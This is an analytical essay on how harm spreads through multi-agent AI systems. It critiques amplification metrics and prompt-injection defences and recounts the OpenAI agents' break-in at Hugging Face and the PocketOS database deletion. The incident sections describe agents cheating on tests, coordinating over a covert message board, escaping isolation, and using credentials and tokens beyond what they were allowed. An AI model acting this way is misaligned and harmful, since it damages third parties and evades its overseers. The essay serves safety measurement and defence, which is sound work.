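The experiment has 12 scenarios, three for each of four kinds of attack. Each scenario has 100 requests, half of which are meant to trigger the attack. The table gives the average results without any defence.

| Attack | Amplification ratio | Attacks that succeeded | Impact score | Global deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised agent | 3.91 | 58% | 0.18 | 0.87 |
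| Several colluding agents | 1.47 | 69% | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| False information in shared context | 1.64 | 71% | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| Delayed or recurring attack | 1.49 | 60% | 0.49 | 1.12 |

The attack on one agent has by far the highest ratio and the lowest value in every other column. An operator who ranked the attacks by ratio would prioritize the one that did the least damage. Rahman and colleagues also warn against ranking the attacks by success rate alone, because the delayed attacks succeeded less often than collusion but had a much greater impact.

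Some of the differences are too small to support a ranking. Shared context led to only three more successful attacks out of 150 than collusion did. The delayed attacks skip two requests and then fire on every third, and judging by their percentages, there were only 16 or 17 per scenario. In one of these scenarios, 3 of 16 attacks succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 43%.

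The ratio also depends heavily on how many agents the attacker controls at the start. A transfer involves five specialists, so if all five deviated equally, the ratio would be 5 with one attacked agent and 1.67 with three. In the transfer scenarios, the measured ratios were 4.62 and 3.66 with one attacked agent, and 1.48 and 1.85 with three colluding agents. Much of the gap between 3.91 and 1.47 could therefore come from the number of agents attacked at the start. Rahman and colleagues recognise that collusion starts with a large local deviation, which leaves less room for the ratio to grow.

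Because the attacked agents are in both totals, the definition can be rewritten as

ratio = 1 + (deviation of the other agents / deviation of the attacked agents).

The ratio therefore can't fall below 1, so unlike the gain along a chain of agents, it can't show that a system shrinks errors. Yet one result in the paper is 0.993. An AI scorer gave the attacked agents a total of 0.32 but all the agents together only 0.31, which suggests that the two totals came from different sets of scores.

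### When a defence changes the ratio

Rahman and colleagues compared four defences with a baseline of no defence. React-sandwich adds warnings to the agents' prompts not to trust outside content. LlamaFirewall and ToolSafe check an agent's tool calls before they run. IntegrityGuard, which the researchers designed, checks a specialist's finished trace and blocks its output if the agent worked on the wrong account, contradicted its own tool results or obeyed an injected instruction.

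| Defence | One agent | Collusion | Shared context | Delayed | Legitimate requests handled properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 69% | 71% | 60% | 97% to 100% |
| React-sandwich | 57% | 63% | 68% | 69% | 98% to 100% |
| LlamaFirewall | 33% | 44% | 50% | 40% | 70% to 80% |
| ToolSafe | 47% | 63% | 68% | 65% | 91% to 96% |
| IntegrityGuard | 25% | 12% | 5% | 8% | 60% to 88% |

The middle columns show how many attacks succeeded. IntegrityGuard stopped the most attacks, but it also blocked or degraded 12% to 40% of legitimate requests and used 15% to 80% more tokens than no defence. The paper's appendix prints the same prompt for LlamaFirewall and ToolSafe, so the comparison between them is less informative than it looks.

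In the scenario with a false share price, IntegrityGuard cut successful attacks from 44% to 6% and the ratio of global to local deviation from 3.44 to 1.52. The lower ratio is not evidence that the error spread less, because global deviation was 0.55 both with and without the defence. The ratio fell only because local deviation rose from 0.16 to 0.36. Local deviation probably rose because IntegrityGuard replaces a suspicious output with a blocking message, which differs from the clean output more than a subtly false number does.

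By contrast, LlamaFirewall raised the ratio in the same scenario from 3.44 to 4.38, mainly because local deviation fell slightly. It still reduced successful attacks from 44% to 30%. A lower ratio is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a better defence.

An agent also counts as deviating when it rightly raises an alarm. Suppose a fraud-checking agent approves a transfer in the clean run but notices the wrong account in the attacked run and blocks the payment. Its stance and its block status both change, and each change gets the maximum score. Global deviation and the ratio go up even though the agent prevented a theft. To avoid this, researchers could compare both runs with the correct outcome for the request and count only changes that move away from it.

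The impact score partly does this, but it has a similar weakness. IntegrityGuard cut successful attacks through shared context from 71% to 5%, but average impact only from 0.33 to 0.27. A blocked request probably still loses points for skipped checks or an unfinished task, so the score seems to mix theft with interruption. An operator would want separate figures for the two, since a delayed transfer usually costs far less than a stolen one.

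### How much do two clean runs differ?

A language model often gives different answers to the same request, so some deviation would occur even without an attack. Researchers can measure this deviation by running each request twice without the attack and comparing the results. Rahman and colleagues describe one clean run and one attacked run per request, and they report neither a comparison of two clean runs nor confidence intervals.

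This omission could account for a large part of the ratio. Suppose five agents each deviate by 0.15 between any two runs by chance, and an attack adds 0.10 to one agent's deviation without affecting the others. Local deviation is then 0.25, global deviation is 0.85, and the ratio is 3.4, although the attack's effect has not spread. In the scenario where the risk agent understates a risk, the other agents have a combined deviation of 0.85. If this comes from the other four specialists in a transfer, they deviate by about 0.21 each, and chance variation of that size would explain all of it.

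Chance variation may explain the result here. The router is instructed to give each specialist only its own part of the task. In the $3,875 transfer, it sent the fraud agent a request to investigate account A041 that didn't mention the false risk rating. It is hard to see how the rating could have changed the fraud agent's report unless the agent read the rating in shared memory.

A false rating can still lead the decision gate to approve a transfer that it would otherwise have rejected, and the customer-service agent then sends money that it would not have sent in the clean run. But the gate may add its own variation. Rahman and colleagues call it deterministic, but it ran on GPT-4o mini, the same language model as the agents.

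The scoring formula can also produce a deviation when an agent's output is the same in both runs. The stance score is 0 only if both outputs approve or both reject, 1 if they take opposite stances, and 0.5 in every other case. Read literally, the formula gives a stance score of 0.5 to two identical fraud reports that neither approve nor reject anything. With equal weights, that adds 0.1 to the agent's rule-based score.

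The existing traces may be enough to settle the question. In each scenario, at least 50 of the 100 requests don't trigger the attack, so the two runs of those requests should differ only by chance. Their average deviation would give a baseline to subtract, provided that they resemble the requests that do trigger it. In the invented example, subtracting 0.15 for each agent leaves 0.10 for the attacked agent and 0.10 for the whole system, a ratio of 1. (Dividing by such a small remainder is unreliable, so the extra deviation in the other agents is a better figure to report.)

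The impact score already has such a baseline, because Rahman and colleagues also calculated it for the clean runs. Without a defence, the clean runs scored 0.04 to 0.06 on average. Subtracting this baseline leaves an impact of 0.12 for attacks on one agent and 0.45 for delayed attacks. The evidence that the attacks did damage is therefore stronger than the evidence that the damage spread from agent to agent.

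### The figures 17.2 and 4.4

People often quote two other amplification factors, 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. They come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, in which Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system. The study covers 260 configurations of nine models, five architectures and six sets of tasks. The factors describe mistakes that agents made in ordinary work, not planted errors.

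Independent agents cannot have failed 17 times as often as a single agent in this study, because the single agents already failed at 53% of the tasks. The table compares the published factors with failure rates calculated from the study's average success rates.

| Architecture | Published factor | Tasks failed | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
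| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized (full mesh) | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Centralized (star) | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues distinguish two measures of amplification. The task-level factor is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's. They put it at about 1.1 to 1.3, though the averages in the table give a slightly lower range. The published factors are trace-level estimates of how much extra work results from coordination failures between agents, based on the tokens in the traces.

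The task-level factor also varies greatly with the task. An orchestrated group failed 0.57 times as often as a single agent on financial research, which agents can easily divide into separate questions. Independent agents failed 1.92 times as often as a single agent on Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before.

The trace-level factor is hard to interpret for independent agents. They never communicate, and their coordination failure rate is 0% under the study's classification of errors. They also took only 58% more turns than a single agent, so their factor of 17.2 can't be a ratio of total work. Their rate of factual errors, another of the study's measures, was only 4.6% higher than a single agent's. The same systems have an amplification factor of 17.2, 1.18 or 1.05, depending on the measure.

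The trace-level factor was also a weak predictor of success. When Kim and colleagues included it in a statistical model with other properties of the systems, its main effect was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.658), though it interacted significantly with how well a single agent performed on the task (p = 0.022). But each architecture has one fixed value of the factor, so the 260 configurations contain only five different values, and the data can't separate the factor's effect from those of other differences between architectures. The study's 95% confidence interval for the figure of 17.2 is 14.3 to 20.1, which describes the precision of the token estimate but doesn't show that the estimate tracks harm.

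The low value for centralized systems may still reflect a real effect, because an orchestrator can check workers' outputs before combining them. The rate of logical contradictions was 9.1% in centralized systems, compared with 16.8% in independent ones. This reduction of almost half is useful, but it is far smaller than the fourfold difference between 17.2 and 4.4.

### An upper limit on how often a group fails

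Basic probability limits the task-level factor. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, considers n agents that each do one part of a job and each make an error with probability p. The job fails if any error goes uncaught. With no reviewer and independent errors, the probability of failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for harmful steps in a session. This is at most n × p, and a single agent fails with probability p, so the group fails at most n times as often. If a reviewer catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d).

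In Banu's example, three agents write parts of a software change and each has a 10% error rate. The change fails 27.1% of the time, 2.71 times as often as one agent's part. A reviewer who catches half of the errors lowers the failure rate to 14.3%, which is 1.43 times one agent's error rate.

The n-fold limit holds even if the errors are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. But it assumes that agents err no more often in the group than alone. That assumption fails when agents mislead one another, as in the experiments where an outdated notice spread through six agent frameworks.

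Banu notes that most of the groups in the study by Kim and colleagues had three agents, which would make the limit 3. The reported 17.2 is far above that, and Banu warns against treating 17.2 and 4.4 as values of this formula. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time. At that rate, at least one of three independent agents would fail 89.9% of the time, which is 1.68 times as often. The measured factor of 1.18 is lower, perhaps because the workers' tasks overlapped and one worker's error didn't always spoil the result.

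The limit applies to the probability of failure, and severity can move in the opposite direction. If three agents each have a 10% error rate and fail independently, the factor is 2.71 and the chance that all three fail at once is 1 in 1,000. If they shared one fault and always failed together, the factor would fall to 1, but the chance that all three fail at once would rise to 1 in 10.

### What a sound measurement would report

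One argument for using a ratio is that a success rate treats all successful attacks alike. Rahman and colleagues argue that a small change with large consequences is more worrying than a large, obvious change with the same consequences, because it shows that the system turned a minor deviation into a major one. A reviewer who checked only the attacked agent might also miss the small change. This is a good reason to use the ratio when deciding where to add checks, but a poor reason to use it as a measure of severity, as two invented systems show.

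| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss where the error enters | $200 | $50,000 |
| Average loss across the system | $2,000 | $60,000 |
| Ratio | 10 | 1.2 |
| Average difference between two clean runs | $50 | $500 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of attacked runs | $9,000 | $2 million |

System A amplifies errors much more, but only system B could bankrupt a small company. A useful report would give all five rows, starting with the absolute loss against a stated baseline. Harms other than financial loss would need their own rows.

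The difference between clean runs shows how much of the other figures could be due to chance. If two clean runs of system A typically differed by $1,800, chance could account for most of its average loss of $2,000. Researchers should also repeat the attacked run several times for each request, because comparing one clean run with one attacked run can't distinguish an attack that always does moderate damage from one that occasionally does a great deal.

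The last row is the hardest to fill in. Most of the HARP scenarios were designed to have 50 attacks, and an outcome that follows one attack in 100 has a 61% chance of never appearing in that many. After 300 attacks without such an outcome, an operator can be 95% confident that its rate is below 1%, but still knows nothing about how large the loss would be. Estimating the average loss in the worst 1% would take thousands of runs, or tests that target the agents with the largest payment limits.

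It would also help to vary the size of the planted error and the agent that receives it. Testing ten sizes of error would show whether the loss grows gradually or jumps at a threshold.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

The agents in the HARP experiment ran on GPT-4o mini, while three of the four defences used the newer GPT-5.4 nano. The attack success rates are the results least likely to hold for other models and attackers, because a stronger model may notice a false account number more often and a stronger attacker may hide it better. The experiment also excluded attackers who adapt to the defence, so it may overstate how well the defences would work in practice.

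Kim and colleagues used models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. When they checked their statistical model against some newer models on one set of web-browsing tasks, its predictions of the groups' success rates were off by about 6 percentage points on average. That is encouraging for web browsing, but the check didn't test the trace-level factors.

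The problems with the ratios themselves don't depend on the model. Counting the attacked agents in both totals keeps the HARP ratio at 1 or above, and an agent that raises a correct alarm always deviates from its clean run.

Better models can raise the task-level factor. If a single agent's failure rate dropped from 53.4% to 5%, the chance that at least one of three independent agents fails would drop from 89.9% to 14.3%, but the factor would rise from 1.68 to 2.85. An operator who tracked only the factor would think the upgrade had made the system worse. And if the operator responded to the lower failure rate by raising each agent's payment limit from $100 to $10,000, a single failure could cost 100 times as much, with no change in the failure rate or the factor.

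## How severe have real incidents been?

AI agents have so far done much less damage than several older automated systems that followed fixed rules. Two agent incidents from 2026 have detailed first-hand accounts. In July, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In April, one coding agent deleted a small company's entire database. Both incidents could have caused far larger losses.

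### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had deliberately switched off some safeguards and run the agents in an environment designed to isolate them from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

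The trouble began when the test accidentally included tasks that no agent could have solved, and agents that received them started looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them left a request for help in a service that all the agents used to install software. Other agents found it and replied, and they began using the service as a message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how they got them. OpenAI had not built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

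More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours, and about 1,200 had used it by the end of 13 July. On 10 July an agent posted login credentials of Hugging Face users that it had found on the public internet. The next day an agent found a way to extract internal data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent confirmed the method and posted it, and hundreds more switched to the attack, mainly to look for clues about the scoring. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one server process to having administrator-level access in several server clusters.

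Every agent on the board could read every post, so a single discovery could lead hundreds of agents to act at once. Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and even if the total was only 20,000, just 6% of them used the board. The behaviour seems to spread very easily among agents that read the board, though it was fairly uncommon across all the agents running.

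The confirmed loss was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face rebuilt servers, replaced credentials and brought in outside specialists, but its disclosure doesn't give the cost.

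The agents had access to much more than was lost. They ran code on 41 of the worker processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), which summarises the company's findings, adds that they read one stored secret containing 136 keys and gained permission to change source code. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on its credential and key stores. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed the change, but it never reached a release.

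Hugging Face could undo much of this by replacing stolen keys and rebuilding servers, but not all of the data exposure. The agents copied some private material to public pages, part of it encrypted, and anyone who downloaded it may still have it. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its database, but that finding covers only the records it examined.

Many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators, ended around the start of 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. OpenAI did not stop the attack. It noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the break-in a day later. The size of the loss therefore depended partly on chance.

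The alert on 19 July came from another group of agents, which were running on a different model in a separate test. These agents found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own software service. They then gained control of a cluster and may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. Stopping the original agents had not removed the danger, because other agents could still use the key material they had stored.

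### A deleted database that came back

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working for the company when it seems to have run into a credential mismatch in a test environment. It then found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete what turned out to be the live storage volume. Rahman and colleagues describe the incident in the introduction to their HARP paper without naming PocketOS, but the details match.

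The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that deleting the database took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. The call also deleted the backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because the backups were on the same volume as the live data and the token had broad permissions. Only one agent was involved, so nothing spread between agents. The token's permissions allowed a single step to cause great harm.

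OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". The incident also affected rental companies, since according to Crane some of them cannot operate without PocketOS's software. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand.

Railway later recovered the data, according to a message from Crane dated 27 April and reproduced by Tom's Hardware. Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's blog that the customer was running again with all its data. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (2026), cites the company's explanation that it had used separate off-site backups. Nothing had interrupted the deletion, but the harm was limited because the agent's call did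 not destroy this off-site copy.

So no data was permanently lost, and the lasting loss was the interruption and the work of rebuilding. Rahman and colleagues call the outcome "irreversible harm", which is wrong if they mean PocketOS. The OECD entry has the same problem. Both descriptions match what Crane believed on the first day.

The accident didn't require an AI agent either. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had lost a production database by deleting the wrong volume. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. The harm was severe mostly because one command could destroy everything, whoever issued it.

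### Three failures without AI agents

Official investigations and company reviews give firmer figures for three earlier failures. The table relies on the joint report on the 2010 crash by the two American market regulators (the SEC and the CFTC), the SEC's case against Knight Capital, and statements by CrowdStrike and Microsoft.

| | Market crash, 6 May 2010 | Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 |
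|---|---|---|---|
| Initial change | A program started to sell $4.1 billion of futures without regard to price | Staff failed to install new code on one of eight servers | The company sent out one faulty configuration update |
| How the effect grew | Other programs passed the contracts back and forth, and many traders then withdrew | 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million market orders | Computers that received the update crashed |
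| Realised loss | No official total | Over $460 million | No official total |
| Reach | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% off | 397 million shares in 154 stocks | 8.5 million computers, under 1% of all Windows machines |
| Reversibility | Most prices recovered within about 20 minutes, and exchanges cancelled the extreme trades | Exchanges cancelled trades in only a few stocks | About 99% of machines were back after ten days, many after repair by hand |
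| What stopped it | An automatic five-second pause in futures trading | Staff stopped the system after 45 minutes | CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes |

Knight Capital is the clearest case of a small error causing a very large loss. Its software sent about 19,000 orders to the market for each customer order it was meant to fill, and the firm lost more than $2 million per customer order. During the 45-minute incident, staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which caused those servers to malfunction too.

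The 2010 crash fits the pattern less well, because a sale of $4.1 billion isn't a small change. The fall in share prices is also a poor measure of the harm. Investors who held their shares through those 20 minutes lost almost nothing, while those who sold at the bottom could lose most of their shares' value unless an exchange cancelled the trade.

### What carries over to agents

Agents can do damage as quickly as these systems did. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, which left little time for a careful diagnosis, and at PocketOS nobody had time to react. Each harmful action can also look valid on its own. Knight's orders were in the normal format, and Railway's system accepted the deletion because the request included a genuine token.

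People failed to act on warnings in both kinds of system. Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened on 1 August 2012. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced it to agents using the software service as a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

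The biggest difference is what happens after somebody removes the fault. When CrowdStrike withdrew its update, no further computers received it. OpenAI's agents were harder to stop. On 5 and 6 July, after discovering that agents had taken over the software service, OpenAI took that installation offline, removed a shared credential from new work and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July. A day later, agents were exchanging messages by a new method. Counting only the time up to the first repair would have underestimated how long the incident lasted.

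Reach can also change during an incident. Knight's software could only trade shares, so an assessor could have listed everything within its reach. The agents at Hugging Face found credentials as they went, and each credential could give them access to more systems. The refund agents in the invented example are closer to Knight's software, as long as they can only issue refunds.

The 2010 crash also happened in a market with common rules. One exchange could pause futures trading for everybody, and others could cancel trades afterwards. No comparable authority exists for agents that move from one company's systems to another's. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until a week after Hugging Face had cut them off.

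### Realised and potential severity

Realised severity is the damage an event did. Potential severity is the damage the same event would have done if a stated circumstance had been different. For example, without the off-site backup, PocketOS would have lost everything it couldn't rebuild by hand.

By realised severity, no agent incident made public so far appears to meet the thresholds in California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The break-in at Hugging Face resembles the conduct that SB 53 describes, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but nothing in the published accounts suggests damage on that scale. The cryptocurrency that an agent gave away in February 2026 was worth at most about $450,000, less than a two-thousandth of the dollar threshold. (The EU's "serious incident" has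 no minimum amount, so a smaller loss could qualify.)

Potential severity is harder to judge. The agents at Hugging Face gained permission to change source code, and a harmful change in a release could have affected everyone who installed it. The agents had little reason to make such a change. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents with the same access and a different goal might have done far more damage, though they would still have needed to get a harmful change through Hugging Face's release process.

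Near misses matter because they can reveal this kind of reach before anyone suffers a loss. In the days before the break-in, agents at OpenAI replaced a trusted software package in a shared store with one of their own. OpenAI's systems could have run it automatically the next time they started certain test machines. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened, so the realised harm was close to zero, but the agents had shown that they could plant software where other parts of the company would trust it.

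The score for such an event depends on which alternative course of events the scorer imagines. Suppose the retailer's employee happens to notice the wrong policy line after one minute. At the ceiling rate, the realised loss is $10,000. If the employee had missed it and an alarm had gone off after ten minutes, the loss would have been $100,000. If nobody had noticed for an eight-hour shift, it would have been $4.8 million. The largest loss is 480 times the smallest, although the mistake is the same in all three cases.

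An assessor can limit the guesswork by naming the safeguard that held and estimating the loss if only that safeguard had failed. The chance of that failure is a separate estimate, and multiplying the two would hide how severe the loss would have been.

Incident databases rarely record this much detail. The OECD's monitor classifies events as incidents or hazards, which roughly separates harm that has happened from harm that could happen. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) describes the break-in as direct harm to property and organisational assets, and the entry on PocketOS also cites direct harm. The classification doesn't show that the PocketOS event involved a single deletion, while the Hugging Face break-in involved administrator-level access at a company that supplies much of the AI industry.

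Observers also disagree about how much weight to give the break-in. One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot". *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* objects that one unusual test with reduced safeguards is weak evidence of how often agents will do this. Both can be right, since a test that reveals little about how often such events will happen can still be a warning about how bad one could become.

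### The errors that nobody reports

Published incidents are a poor guide to how strongly systems usually amplify errors, because errors that die out rarely become public. For example, OpenAI's report describes an agent that could not complete a spreadsheet task without internet access. On 8 May it tried to break out of its environment, but it failed and left behind only a stray file. Outsiders would probably never have heard of the attempt without the investigation into the later break-in.

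Publishing only the larger incidents can greatly distort estimates of how far errors spread. Suppose that each affected agent in a big fleet passes an error to 0.5 others on average (a branching ratio of 0.5), so the average error affects two agents in total, and that companies publish a report only when an error reaches ten or more. If the number of agents each one passes the error to follows a Poisson distribution, about 1 error in 73 leads to a report, and the average reported error affects 13 agents. A reader who took these reports as typical would estimate a branching ratio of 0.92 instead of 0.5, and would wrongly conclude that the fleet was close to the threshold for runaway spread, which is 1.

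The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, such as escaping from a test, fabricating results or defying a user's wishes. So the break-in wasn't the only case of its kind, but the rate is unknown because nobody has published how many runs the 44 cases came from.

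Interest in AI also affects which incidents people hear about. The PocketOS deletion made international news, while the customer who had deleted a production database by hand got a reply on a support forum. Counting news stories would therefore suggest that agents delete databases far more often than people do, whether or not that is true.

Severe incidents can also stay hidden, or be recorded without being linked to the AI agents that caused them. Hugging Face recognised early that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but it still didn't know whose model was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. The link to OpenAI emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. If OpenAI had deleted the files, the attacker might still be unknown.

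The people who write the reports have their own incentives. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) warns that such a disclosure is also marketing, because it advertises what the model can do. Wijk and colleagues describe pressure in the opposite direction. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Hugging Face's independent records make the main facts of the break-in more certain than they would be if they came from a single company's account.

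Incidents can still show how much harm is possible. Knight's loss shows that faulty software can cost one firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes, no matter how many similar faults did no harm. Reports of the largest losses may also be nearly complete, since nobody could have concealed 8.5 million crashed computers. That is why insurers can estimate how much rarer large cyber losses are at greater sizes. This isn't possible yet for AI agents, because there are few large incidents and most, including the break-in at Hugging Face, have no published loss in dollars.

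## How can the worst outcome be limited?

To limit the worst outcome, an operator has to reduce the harm an event can do or make the event impossible. At PocketOS, the off-site copy of the data made the deletion far less harmful, although it did not make it less likely. A proofreader for the retailer's policy document does not limit the worst outcome, because proofreading makes wrong lines rarer without reducing the harm each one can do.

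### What each measure limits

| Measure | Effect on probability | Effect on severity |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Rule out some harmful actions | Limit the accounts, records or money within reach |
| Cap on each payment | None | Limits one payment, but not the total |
| Spending or rate cap for the whole fleet | None | Limits the loss per hour, but not the number of hours |
| Segmentation | Little | Limits how far an error spreads from one starting point |
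| Delay before an action takes effect | Lowers it if someone checks in time | Limits the loss to actions that nobody cancels in time |
| Reversal afterwards | None | Reduces the loss by whatever people can recover |
| Human review | Lowers it | None for a single action that gets through |
| Shutdown | Usually none for the first harmful action | Limits how long the harm continues |
| Removal of a dangerous ability | Zero for that action, if no other route exists | Takes that action out of the worst case |

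Rahman et al. and Xie et al. tested defences that block manipulated outputs or false messages. These defences mainly make an attack less likely to succeed. Running the agents on different models makes it less likely that they all fail at once, though they still could.

How much review reduces a loss depends on whether the loss comes from many small events or one large one. If an error in a policy document leads to 6,000 small wrongful refunds an hour, totaling $600,000, a reviewer who catches 95% of them cuts the loss to about $30,000 an hour. The same reviewer can't reduce the damage from a single $80,000 transfer that they miss. A reviewer who checks the refunds against the same incorrect document will approve all 6,000.

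### The refund agents with a cap

Without a limit on the whole fleet, the 200 refund agents can pay out $600,000 an hour. If staff notice the wrong policy line after four hours, the loss can reach

4 hours × $600,000 = $2.4 million.

Now suppose the retailer's payment service refuses any refund that would bring the fleet's total above $20,000 in any 60 minutes, and the retailer stops all refunds within two hours of the error taking effect. The loss is then at most

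2 hours × $20,000 = $40,000.

That is a sixtieth of the original figure, because the cap reduces the loss by a factor of 30 and the earlier stop halves what remains.

The phrase "any 60 minutes" matters because many systems reset their counters on the hour. At the ceiling rate, the fleet spends $20,000 in two minutes. If the error took effect at 9:58 and the retailer stopped it at 11:58, the agents could spend the allowances for three different clock hours, or $60,000.

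The cap also does little to limit the loss from a slow error. In the milder version of the example, where the wrong line affects one case in 20, the agents lose $12,000 an hour and may never reach the cap. If nobody notices for 30 days, the loss is $8.6 million. A sudden error is easier to notice, because the fleet hits its cap within minutes and the retailer can treat that as an alarm.

A fixed budget would limit the total paid out even if nobody noticed the error. The retailer could load $40,000 into the refund account and require a person to approve each further payment into it. If legitimate refunds run at $8,000 an hour and a slow error adds $12,000 an hour, the account would be empty in two hours. But the budget won't limit the total if the person approves every top-up without checking.

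### Conditions for the $40,000 limit

The limit of $40,000 is a bound, which means that it holds only under stated conditions.

**The cap has to be enforced outside the agents.** An agent can misread or ignore a prompt instruction to stay below $20,000, and no agent knows what the other 199 have spent. The payment service has to track the total and refuse any payment that would exceed the cap. It must also reserve the money before it approves a refund. Otherwise, if 200 agents each requested a $100 refund at the same moment, the service could check every request against a total of $19,900 and approve them all. The fleet would then have spent $39,900, almost twice the cap.

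Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend several barriers, one inside another: an isolated process, restricted files, restricted network access, rate limits and a budget cap. Each barrier can stop something that another misses. The paper catalogues designs and does not test how well the barriers work.

**The cap has to cover every way to pay.** Suppose the agents can also issue a $50 voucher in each case, and the payment service doesn't count vouchers. The agents could then give away another $300,000 an hour, and the retailer could lose up to $640,000 in two hours. An agent could also get around the cap through another agent. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", an agent that uses its permission on behalf of an agent that lacks it, because it treats the request as authorised. For example, a refund agent that has reached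 its limit could ask an accounts agent to pay the customer.

Shutting down the 200 agents has to include cancelling any refunds they have approved that are still queued and stopping any helpers they have started. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass automatically from an orchestrator to every agent it has started, with a limit on how long each agent can run in case the signal fails. They also point out that withdrawing a permission has to interrupt tasks already under way. If a system checks permissions only at the start of a task, an agent could finish a long run of refunds after losing permission to issue them.

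The $40,000 also includes only refunds. The error could still cause other harm, such as delays for honest customers, and the cap may add to those delays.

### Why separate caps for each agent fall short

An hourly cap for each agent is better than the existing $100 limit on each refund, but the total still depends on the number of agents. If each agent may pay out $1,000 an hour, 200 agents can pay out $200,000 in one hour and $400,000 in two.

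To limit the total to $20,000 an hour with separate caps, the retailer would have to cap each agent at $100 an hour, enough for one full refund in 30 cases. An agent that received three valid $100 claims would have to turn two of them away, even while agents with no valid claims left their allowances unused. A shared cap lets any agent use what the others haven't spent.

Even the strict version fails if the number of agents can change. If the system starts 200 more agents on a busy day, the total doubles to $40,000 an hour. An agent that restarts under a new identity may also receive a fresh allowance. Individual caps therefore limit the total only when combined with a cap on the number of agents and a record of what each identity has spent.

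### Can review or reversal replace prevention?

Refunds are fairly easy to cap because each one is small, but a single irreversible action may cause an unacceptable loss. Nagaraj and Lee argue that for such actions, neither review nor reversal can replace prevention, by which they mean making the action impossible, for instance by withholding a permission.

Their Theorem 1.6 is a lower limit on the expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst share of sessions. Let θ be the smallest irreversible loss, p the probability of one per session in the worst scenario considered, and τ the level of the expected shortfall. Without prevention, the expected shortfall is at least

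θ × min(1, p / (1 − τ)),

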